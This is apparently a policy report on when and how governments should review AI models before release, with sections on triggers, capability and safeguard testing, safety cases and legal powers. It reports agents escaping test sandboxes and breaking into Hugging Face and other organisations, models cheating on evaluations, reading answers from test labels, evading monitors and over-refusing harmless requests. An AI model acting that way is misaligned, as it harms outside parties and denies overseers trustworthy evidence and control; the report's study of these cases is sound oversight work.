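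In practice, the trigger may cover more than the order suggests. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He could not find out why officials keep this quiet.

### Developer size and intended use

Legislators can also exempt small companies by setting a minimum revenue or training budget. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Large companies' products reach more people at launch, but a small start-up can rent a frontier model and turn it into a companion chatbot for teenagers. The number of users would measure exposure better than revenue does, but a new product has no users before launch.

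The EU AI Act has separate rules that depend on what a system is for. It prohibits a few practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation, and treats other uses as high-risk, among them sorting job applicants, deciding who gets credit and marking exams. This approach works well for systems built to do one job. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, explain that developers train such a system on examples with known answers, so an evaluator can hold some examples back and count the system's mistakes on them. Many of these systems also raise the same concerns about fairness and transparency, whether they are used to screen tenants or borrowers.

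A company that offers a companion persona will probably describe the persona's purpose as entertainment, which is on neither list. The persona might still break the ban on manipulation, but someone would have to show that it manipulates people, which is the kind of fact a review is meant to establish.

### Why general-purpose models make poor targets

Wang and Barocas argue that the problem is the models' generality. The same model can screen job applicants, where the worry is discrimination; write children's stories, where it is unsuitable content; draft legal documents, where it is leaks of confidential information; and produce computer code, where it is security flaws. These uses share only technical properties such as compute and size, which are easy to measure but a poor guide to any of these risks. Rules based on them end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Testing the model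 by itself only partly solves the problem, because its behaviour depends heavily on how each company adapts and instructs it.

A company can turn a harmless model into a risky feature with small changes and no retraining. Suppose a regulator approves a general chatbot in March. In April the company writes a page of instructions telling the chatbot to play a devoted friend called Robin. In May it adds memory, so Robin can ask a 14-year-old about last week's quarrel with her mother. In June it lets Robin send unprompted messages, including some at midnight. The training compute is the same as in March and the scores on a cyber benchmark would be much the same, so anyone who looked only at the model would find nothing new to review.

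Wang and Barocas conclude that regulators should concentrate on uses and their effects. That is right for Robin, but every product built on a model may inherit a skill such as hacking, and testing the model for that skill takes less work than testing each product.

### Functions, users and three invented launches

A trigger for Robin would have to specify functions and users. A legislator might require review of any feature that acts as a friend or partner to minors, makes intimate images of real people, copies a real person's voice, or takes actions online without a human approving each one. A company can tell from its own design documents whether it is building one of these. The requirement would apply regardless of the company's size or whose model it uses.

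Wording the law is difficult, though. If it says "companion", companies will sell affectionate chatbots as study partners to avoid review. If it covers any product that remembers personal details and starts conversations, it also covers a homework tutor that reminds a pupil to practise fractions. A trigger for every product that minors use would include almost any popular chatbot. Users can also ask an ordinary chatbot to play their girlfriend, in which case there is no launch to review. The list can also include only dangers that someone has already thought of.

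The table applies each trigger to three invented launches. A start-up with $3 million in revenue offers teenagers a companion persona with memory, using a model it rents from a large developer. A company with $20 billion in revenue releases a general chatbot whose new model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and is very good at finding security flaws. A ten-person firm publishes the weights of a voice cloner that took 10^22 operations to train.

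| Trigger | Companion persona | General chatbot | Voice cloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 | Missed, though the rented model may count | Caught | Missed |
| Measured cyber capability | Missed, though the rented model may count | Caught | Missed |
| Developer's revenue above $100 million | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| EU prohibited and high-risk uses | Missed, unless someone shows that it manipulates users | Missed, though a customer's use of it may count | Probably missed |
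| Listed functions and users | Caught | Missed, until it can act online by itself | Caught |

The compute, capability and revenue criteria each cover the chatbot but not the other two launches. For these launches, a government that already uses one of these criteria would gain little by adding another, and would do better to add a list of functions. The list cannot replace the other criteria, because it does not cover the chatbot's hacking skills until someone gives the chatbot the means to use them.

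### Updates and features from other firms

Companies change their products constantly after launch, and the amount of computing a change requires is almost useless for deciding whether it needs a new review. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new task, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). New instructions, such as the page that created Robin, require no training computation.

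A regulator could instead require a new review when an update adds a listed function, opens the product to a new group of users, or worsens its results on agreed safety tests by more than a set margin. The company should compare each update with the last version that reviewers examined. If the margin is 5% and the company compares each update only with the one before, ten updates could each raise the rate of harmful answers by 4% and none would trigger a review, though together they would raise the rate by 48%. Changes that only restrict a product should take effect immediately, so that a company that discovers Robin encouraging self-harm does not have to wait a month for permission to stop it. For predictable changes, the regulator could approve a plan in advance, as US regulators do for some medical devices.

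When the feature and the model come from different firms, neither firm has all the information the reviewer needs. The start-up knows what its persona does and who will use it, but may know little about how the developer trained the model. Wang and Barocas point out that the developer, in turn, may not know how others will adapt the model or why. The start-up should therefore submit the feature, and the developer should hand over its test results. If only the developer had to submit anything, nobody would review the persona, and if the start-up also had to answer for the model, it would be making promises it could not check.

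### Open-weight models

Open-weight models should be among the first candidates for review because a developer cannot recall published weights. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, so the standard for clearing its release may be prohibitively high. Reviewers would have to judge how the model behaves without its safeguards and after fine-tuning that a moderately skilled outsider could do.

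In August the White House told developers that its voluntary testing programme would exclude open-weight models. On the same day, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open models (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). The administration's reasons are that open models lower costs and let organisations use AI without sending sensitive data to a provider. These benefits are real, but open models that had passed a test would still have them, so they don't explain why open models should be exempt from testing.

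A limited exemption is easier to defend. Chinese developers already publish increasingly capable open models, and holding back an American one achieves little if people can download something equally dangerous elsewhere. A trigger could therefore require review only when an open model can do something harmful that no published model can already do.

### Use inside the company before release

Every trigger so far has applied to a launch, but in 2026 AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves) damaged outside organisations before any launch.

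On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had left its closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" (Reuters, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach*, 2026). The intrusion lasted five days, and the agent was apparently looking for the answers to its test (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other*, 2026).

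The news prompted Anthropic to check its own records, and on July 30 it announced that models under test had broken into three organisations earlier in the year. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed until that week. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a contractor over internet access. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find the three cases, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One of the models was for internal research and Anthropic never intended to release it generally, so a check before public release would never have applied to it.

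In August AISI, an official tester, disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, Nextgov reported. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it and AISI found no resulting harm. OpenAI strengthened its security after the Hugging Face incident, but agents escaped again in September and the company paused training a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

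In these cases the danger arose during tests, several of which were meant to find out how dangerous the models were. A regulator who waited for the finished test report would have got involved only after the break-ins. Pre-release review can also add to the risk because it requires more such tests, so official testers need containment at least as good as the companies'.

A model can also be dangerous without being released. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three paused.

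The trigger for internal use therefore has to come earlier. Belfield suggested that companies notify the government before a frontier training run and, in time, submit a risk assessment. Compute is most useful as a trigger at this stage because it is one of the few things anyone knows about a model before it is trained. But a compute trigger would not be enough by itself. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Tolmo, told Reuters that his firm's agents had already achieved similar results without the latest models. A second trigger could apply whenever a company lets an agent practise attacks or work unsupervised with access to outside systems, whatever the size of the model.

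Anthropic's 141,000 test runs are too many for a regulator to approve individually. It could instead approve the test environment and the monitoring, and leave the company to run its tests. Even that would bring regulators into research, which the EU AI Act exempts. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

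### Signs that a trigger is too wide or too narrow

When the trigger for review is too wide, the queue grows and reviewers spend less time on each case. Suppose an agency has 40 reviewers who each work 46 weeks a year, and a careful review takes one person six weeks. The agency can do about 300 reviews a year. If the trigger covers every update and 50 companies each update a product weekly, 2,600 cases arrive each year, and reviewers have three and a half working days for each. Reviewers will start to approve cases out of habit. Companies will save up their changes, including security fixes, to avoid submitting them one by one.

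A high approval rate is weak evidence on its own that a trigger is too wide, because companies that expect a review may be fixing their products before they submit them. The agency would learn more by also examining a random sample of launches below the threshold. If reviewers find serious faults in 5% of the products that meet the trigger and in 4% of the sample, the trigger is hardly better at finding faulty products than choosing at random.

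A trigger is probably too narrow if most reports of serious harm concern products that nobody had to submit for review. Other signs are that companies rename a companion as a tutor, move a feature to a small subsidiary, or stop training just below the threshold. The last is hard for outsiders to detect. When Epoch AI used test scores to estimate training compute for models whose actual compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model that seems to have taken 1.5 × 10^25 operations could easily be below the EU's threshold.

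Because the trigger is classified, outsiders do not know how many models the NSA has tested, how many qualified or how long the tests took, so they cannot tell whether its threshold is too high or too low.

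## Judging the evidence before release

Once a company submits a model or feature, reviewers must find out what it can do, who might be hurt and how far to trust the answers. AISI did part of this in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on April 7 and considered too dangerous for general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers only hacking, but AISI has since tested stronger models on harder tasks, so readers can check how well its conclusions held up.

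### Stating the harm and agreeing access

A review starts with a written statement of the harm, because nobody can set a pass mark for "safety" in general. OpenAI has written one for hacking. A model reaches its "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published account of how it tested that model, adds three scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions. For each, OpenAI asks whether the model reduces the skill, time or money an attacker needs.

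For the companion persona, the statement might be that daily use for six months makes depression or self-harm more common among 13- to 17-year-olds. This specifies a group, an outcome and a period, which makes it clear that the company's three-week test on adults did not test the statement.

Reviewers also have to consider uses that the company never intended. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. A review is likely to miss any harm that nobody listed at the start.

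Next, the reviewers and the developer agree on access. Before release, testers need one version of the model with its safeguards on and another with them off, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. They also need enough time and computing power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can request this access but can't require it. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, passed on reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give AISI its new models. By December, however, AISI had published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

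Governments can sometimes get access to a model by asking for a slower launch. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that officials could assess it. Testers who have access may still be unable to use it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its agents acted against outsiders during a test. It resumed most testing around October 1, once it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

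### Testing what the model can do

AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded in 73% of the expert-level ones, which no model could solve before April 2025, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*. The other task was to take over a cyber range, a simulated company network that AISI called The Last Ones. This requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take human professionals about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

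With only 10 attempts, the model's 3 successes give a wide 95% confidence interval for its true success rate, from about 7% to 65%. About five weeks after the announcement, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so this alone is weak evidence of improvement. The newer version's 3 successes in 10 on a second range, which no model had solved before, are better evidence. Either way, the April result applied to a version that Anthropic had already replaced.

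Evaluators often publish a score without any such interval. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does include 95% intervals in its chart of how often each model turned a known flaw into a working attack. But an interval only accounts for chance in the sample of tasks or runs. In another evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, the testers note that their scores on a programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and the amount of computing allowed. AISI likewise found that raising the usual cap on computing changes how capable a model appears. A regulator who compares scores from different laboratories may therefore be seeing differences between the set-ups rather than between the models.

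If a model takes over a simulated network, it can take over at least that network. AISI's range had no active defenders and no security monitoring, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had got it inside. It could not determine whether Mythos Preview was a threat to well-defended ones, according to Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*

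A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the testers may have stopped too soon. When OpenAI's experts set GPT-6 Astra to attack a widely used browser, the model took 29 hours to produce a working attack, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official version.

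Irregular, a private security company, tested the same model on flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts, however, saw Astra break a browser and the core of an operating system that they considered hardened. The two teams may have defined "hardened" differently or given the model different amounts of time and help. A regulator who had only Irregular's results might have rated Astra less dangerous than OpenAI did.

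### Tests that wear out

After April, AISI built harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. As in April, no security team was watching, and an error in the set-up also gave the model a head start. Shanklin (2026) writes in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

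Researchers call a test saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. If the next model also takes over Zero Energy 12 times out of 12, AISI will not be able to tell from the score whether that model is more dangerous. OpenAI has retired two older hacking tests for this reason. Astra scored 100% on one of the replacement tests even at its lowest effort setting, though it may have benefited from recalling published flaws. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test that uses only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

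Tests can also reveal their answers to the model. OpenAI retired a biology test in which the model had to find the one working protein among five candidates, partly because some intermediate versions of the model had read the number of correct answers from a label in the test software. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and it treats its count as a minimum because its automated monitor may miss some cases. TNW's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that no model has yet got a false result past the manual review behind AISI's published results, but that the institute warns such checks may not keep up. OpenAI acknowledges that models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which weakens the evidence from good behaviour.

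### Testing the safeguards

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes clear that its results do not describe what a member of the public could do with the models, because AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off. Reviewers have to test the safeguards separately, by trying to get round them. OpenAI reports that in one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

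An attacker who is refused can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's products have other filters that block many requests the model would have answered. But the refusal rate for single attempts still overstates a model's safety against a persistent attacker. In other tests, OpenAI therefore gives the model credit only if it resists every attempt in a series.

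A reviewer can conclude very little from a report that no jailbreak was found without knowing how hard people looked. Four outside firms tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI showed them which layer had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users cannot see, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks, which it says it has dealt with. Part of OpenAI's search effort used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

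Strict safeguards also block legitimate work. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Reviewers who see only the first pair of figures will think the safeguards have improved without blocking more legitimate work. They also cannot assume that a good result for one product applies to others, because protection varies a great deal between developers and kinds of misuse, as the trade body techUK notes in its account of AISI's findings.

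Anthropic avoided much of this problem with Mythos Preview by giving it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in important software.

### From a few thousand tests to millions of uses

Suppose that the companion persona goes through 3,000 test conversations and never encourages self-harm. The true failure rate p may still be above zero, because a rare failure can easily fail to appear in 3,000 trials. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which such a result would happen only 5% of the time:

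(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05

If a company tests an AI persona n times and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 such trials, the bound is about 0.1%. If people use the persona ten million times a day, a failure rate at that bound means 10,000 failures daily. To show with the same confidence that there will be no more than one failure a day on average, the company would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

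The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true rate could be far lower. The bound can also be too low. If the software that grades the conversations detects only half of the bad replies, the bound doubles to 0.2%. The calculation is valid only if the tests are a fair sample of use, so it doesn't apply if the testers write like polite adults and the users are distressed 14-year-olds.

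Developers often test difficult cases on purpose, so their error rates can overstate how often a feature fails in ordinary use. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a regulator cannot estimate how many people will be harmed by multiplying such a rate by the number of users. For that, the regulator also needs a random sample of realistic conversations. It then has to weigh the result by severity, because one reply that helps somebody build a weapon might be less tolerable than ten thousand clumsy replies a day.

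### Harms that build up over months

Testing more conversations will not reveal a harm that arises from the relationship as a whole. OpenAI tests how its models respond to users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm and emotional reliance, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. Those tests measure whether the model gives a suitable reply, but a persona could give suitable replies every evening for six months while the teenager using it gradually stops seeing friends.

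Detecting whether an AI persona makes teenagers depressed requires following them over time. Suppose that 10% of teenagers would become depressed within a year without the persona and 12% with it. These figures are invented, but an effect of that size would matter a great deal if millions of teenagers used the product. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 3,800 teenagers with the persona and 3,800 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also take a year, far longer than the 30 days the American testing programme allows.

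The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by an international group of experts, suggests testing for dangerous capabilities before release where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse. Where effects accumulate slowly and there is time to step in, it prioritizes continued monitoring and early adjustment. For the persona, that would mean checking its replies to suicidal users before launch and studying loneliness in a staged release with a comparison group. This works only if the company keeps collecting the data and is willing to stop the release when the results are bad.

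### The developer's safety case

Test results alone don't settle whether a system should be released. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, notes that the method comes from industries such as energy and aviation and requires developers to state their assumptions and remaining uncertainties. ARI wants safety cases and independent review for models as capable as Mythos.

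The simplest safety case is that the model cannot do the harm, and in 2024 AISI published a template for making this case about hacking. Mythos Preview's three complete takeovers ruled that argument out for weakly defended networks. Anthropic would have needed a different argument, for example that only trustworthy organisations can use the model or that its safeguards stop everyone else. AISI has also published an example safety case based on safeguards.

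A reviewer's job is to look for the step whose failure would undermine the rest of the safety argument. OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra relies on several layers of protection: the model's own refusals, filters, checks on who may use its strongest hacking skills, and a monitor that checks the model's written reasoning and actions. OpenAI concedes that harm can happen before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the model. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to. The other layers remain, so these weaknesses don't make the release unsafe, but a reviewer should ask whether those layers would be enough without the monitor.

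OpenAI reasonably published only a summary of its internal report on these safeguards, because the full version contains information that could help attackers. But its own leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient, which is a good argument for letting an independent reviewer read the full report in confidence.

Even a sound safety case covers only what the developer controls. ARI notes that dangerous abilities also spread through published research and through companies that copy a model by training on its outputs. Anthropic couldn't stop others from building a model similar to Mythos Preview, even by withholding its own.

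### Writing down the remaining doubt

The reviewers finish by recording which version they tested, with what tools and for how long, what they left out, and what finding would change their conclusion. Otherwise, officials and journalists will read a narrow result as a general one. Even though AISI published its caveats, people drew opposite conclusions from the evidence on Mythos Preview. Epoch AI describes sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests, and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

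Honest reviewers may have to record that they don't know. In August OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It strengthened its protections while it kept testing, and by September it had concluded that the model met the threshold. If it had waited for certainty, it would have worked for weeks on a Critical-level model with weaker protections.

The record also needs correcting when someone finds a mistake. OpenAI published its account of Astra on September 3 and revised the model's results on a test of health conversations on September 22, after discovering that it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly. A regulator who had approved the model based on the original results would need to know about the correction.

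### Who must prove what

Reviewers who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about the release if they use different standards of proof. The table applies three such standards to the persona and to a hypothetical plan to open Mythos Preview to everyone.

| Standard | Who must prove what | Companion persona | Mythos Preview for everyone | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence of danger | The regulator must find signs of serious harm | Passes, because the short tests found nothing | Fails, because it took over a network | Wrongful release |
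| No greater risk than existing products | The developer must show that the product is no worse than what people already use | Depends on how harmful rival companions are | Fails at first, but arguable after the launch of GPT-5.5 | Wrongful release if existing products are harmful, wrongful hold if nothing similar exists |
| Positive showing of safety | The developer must show that the product is acceptably safe | Fails until someone studies teenagers | Fails without much better safeguards | Wrongful hold |

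The absence of evidence of harm is a poor standard when the company decides how much evidence to collect. A trial with 20 volunteers is much less likely to reveal a problem than one with 20,000, so a company does best under that standard by testing as little as it can. OpenAI itself warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Comparison with existing products is more practical. Reviewers can run the same tests on both products, and some errors in the set-up will affect both equally. OpenAI reports most of Astra's safety results next to those of GPT-5.6 Sol. But if existing AI companions harm teenagers, a new one that is equally harmful passes, even though it may reach a hundred times as many people. A short record without disasters is also weak evidence of safety, because three months without a catastrophe are still compatible, at the 95%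 level, with an average of one a month.

Requiring positive evidence of safety gives companies a reason to test thoroughly, but the requirement may be impossible to meet. No company can run 30 million realistic conversations before every launch, or observe a year of use without letting anyone use the product.

The choice should depend on how much harm each mistake would do, as it does in Kaivanto's formula. For an open-weight model that might help attackers shut down a power grid, a wrongful release could be irreversible, so the developer should have to make a positive case. For a new voice in a navigation app, comparison with the old one is enough. For the persona, the company should have to show before launch that the persona responds safely when a teenager mentions suicide, which testers can check in a few weeks. Its long-term effects can be assessed during a staged release, provided that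 the company has agreed in advance which results would end the release.

### Whether anyone can certify a model yet

One objection is that the science of measuring AI is too young to support a certificate. Ziosi and colleagues see no stable scientific consensus on the risks of frontier models, because the technology changes quickly, and most existing standards for managing AI risks were written for narrower systems. When CAISI compared Chinese and American models, it warned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", MeriTalk reported. Pass marks are also partly guesswork. OpenAI set the danger level for one biology test at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called the choice difficult. Astra scored 0.40, but nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at 0.60 rather than at 0.45.

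Few governments could check such a certificate. World Internet Conference experts looked at 24 countries and found most weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. A certificate from a body that cannot test properly might do more harm than having none, because customers would be less cautious and a company could cite it to a jury.

The immaturity of present measurements is a strong argument against certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against holding a model back, because present methods are better at disproving safety than at proving it. Ten runs on an imperfect cyber range were enough to refute the claim that Mythos Preview could not take over a company network, though no number of failed attempts would have proved that claim. If no reviewer decides whether to release a model, the company will decide, using the same measurements and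 with a financial stake in the outcome.

A regulator can therefore give provisional judgments, each limited to one version, one use and a fixed period. Fast progress is a reason to keep the period short. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, performance in some areas doubles every eight months, so a year-old judgment may rest on comparisons with models no longer in use.

The regulator can also certify the company's process instead of its product. An inspector can check whether the company listed the harms it feared, contained its tests, reported every run, and can switch the feature off within an hour. Auditors have long experience of checking facts like these about organisations. In October AISI published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, and inspections could be based on it. But a company can follow every procedure and still launch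 something dangerous, so a certified process should not exempt it from product tests, and the certificate should state plainly that it does not cover the model itself.

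## Legal powers to delay, restrict or withdraw a release

A finding that a feature is risky has no legal effect until someone with the authority to act on it decides what to do. Suppose reviewers report that the companion persona gave bad replies in 6 of 300 test conversations about suicide, and that nobody knows how six months of use would affect a teenager. The official who receives this report has options other than allowing or forbidding the launch.

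| Decision | What it might mean for the persona | What the law must allow | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Everyone gets it on Monday | Nothing special, unless the product needs a permit | New evidence reopens the case |
| Staged release | 5,000 adults get it first, and teenagers later | Limits on who may use a product | Access widens as results reach agreed marks |
| Release on conditions | An age check, and no messages after 10 p.m. | Binding conditions, with penalties | The company shows that a condition is no longer needed |
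| Time-limited hold | No launch for 60 days | An order against a product that nobody has proved harmful | It lapses unless the regulator renews it |
| Refusal | No launch | A rule that the product needs permission | The company applies again with new evidence |
| Withdrawal | The company switches it off after launch | An order against a product already in use | The company fixes the fault |

Without a legal basis, an official can ask a company to delay, restrict or withdraw a release but cannot order it to. In 1952 the US Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute authorised it. A president who ordered a company to shelve a chatbot would face the same question of whether a statute authorised the order. The order also needs written reasons that identify the version, the harm and the evidence, and explain why a milder measure would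 not be enough. If the evidence includes a working method of attack, the official can give the full reasons to the company's lawyers and publish only a summary.

A right of appeal is little use if the court is slow. If a company challenges a 60-day hold and waits a year for a hearing, the hold will have ended and a win can only set a precedent, so a judge has to be able to suspend the order within days. In the EU, a company has two months to ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision, which stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

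If a hold on a release expires automatically, the regulator must present better evidence or let the release go ahead, whereas a hold that lasts until someone lifts it allows the regulator to keep blocking the release by doing nothing.

A company must also be able to meet the terms for lifting a hold before the hold expires. For the persona, the regulator might ask for 3,000 new conversations about suicide without a bad reply, which would put the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A company can do that in a few weeks, but a year-long trial on depression with 7,600 teenagers can't be finished in 60 days. A regulator who keeps renewing the hold until the trial ends has in effect refused the product without saying so. The effect on depression should instead be studied during a staged release.

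### The European Union

Among Western governments, the European Commission has the clearest power to take a general-purpose model off the market. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on such models through the AI Office. Article 91 lets it demand documents. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a demand faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

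The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk once its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". This standard is lower than proof and quite close to the plausible indications that German officials need. The AI Office may first open a dialogue with the company, and if the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The EU can therefore impose conditions on a release without going to court.

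However, no developer needs the Commission's permission to launch a model. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could order a hold on a model that nobody in Europe can use yet.

The incidents last summer, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out of their tests, may settle how far that exemption goes. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, which asked, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc.

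When the inquiry became public, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Article 2 favours the companies because the agents escaped during testing, but the Commission can rely on Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from their *development* as well as from their sale and use. The Commission has a further argument against OpenAI, because the agent that broke into Hugging Face combined an unreleased model with one of OpenAI's GPT models. If the GPT model was already on sale, the whole episode is harder to describe as pre-market research.

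Other parts of the Act cover the companion persona. If a start-up builds the persona on a rented model, a national market surveillance authority can order the start-up to correct or withdraw the persona, provided that it presents a risk and breaks the Act. If the same company makes both the model and the persona, the AI Office takes that role. But the persona probably breaks the Act only if someone can show that it manipulates people, so European regulators have mostly used data protection law to hold back consumer features.

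### The United States: a voluntary scheme with secret terms

No US statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. President Trump's order of June 2 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft he rejected in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Developers may decline, and the order states that nothing in its framework authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, permitting, or preclearance requirement", as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains.

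That bar limits only what officials may do under the framework and leaves every other statute unchanged. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic suspended them for all users. Officials who want to stop a release can look for a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, but such a law will usually lack the deadlines and standards that a law about AI releases would have.

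Companies also have reasons to accept an invitation from a government that can do this. Morrison Foerster notes that a developer that takes part can help choose the trusted partners and build credibility with national security agencies. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as "voluntary in form" and points to the mechanisms behind it, including the classified benchmark and a review period that the government manages. VandeHei reports that officials have rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If that is correct, the United States is already delaying and refusing releases, though no law provides for this.

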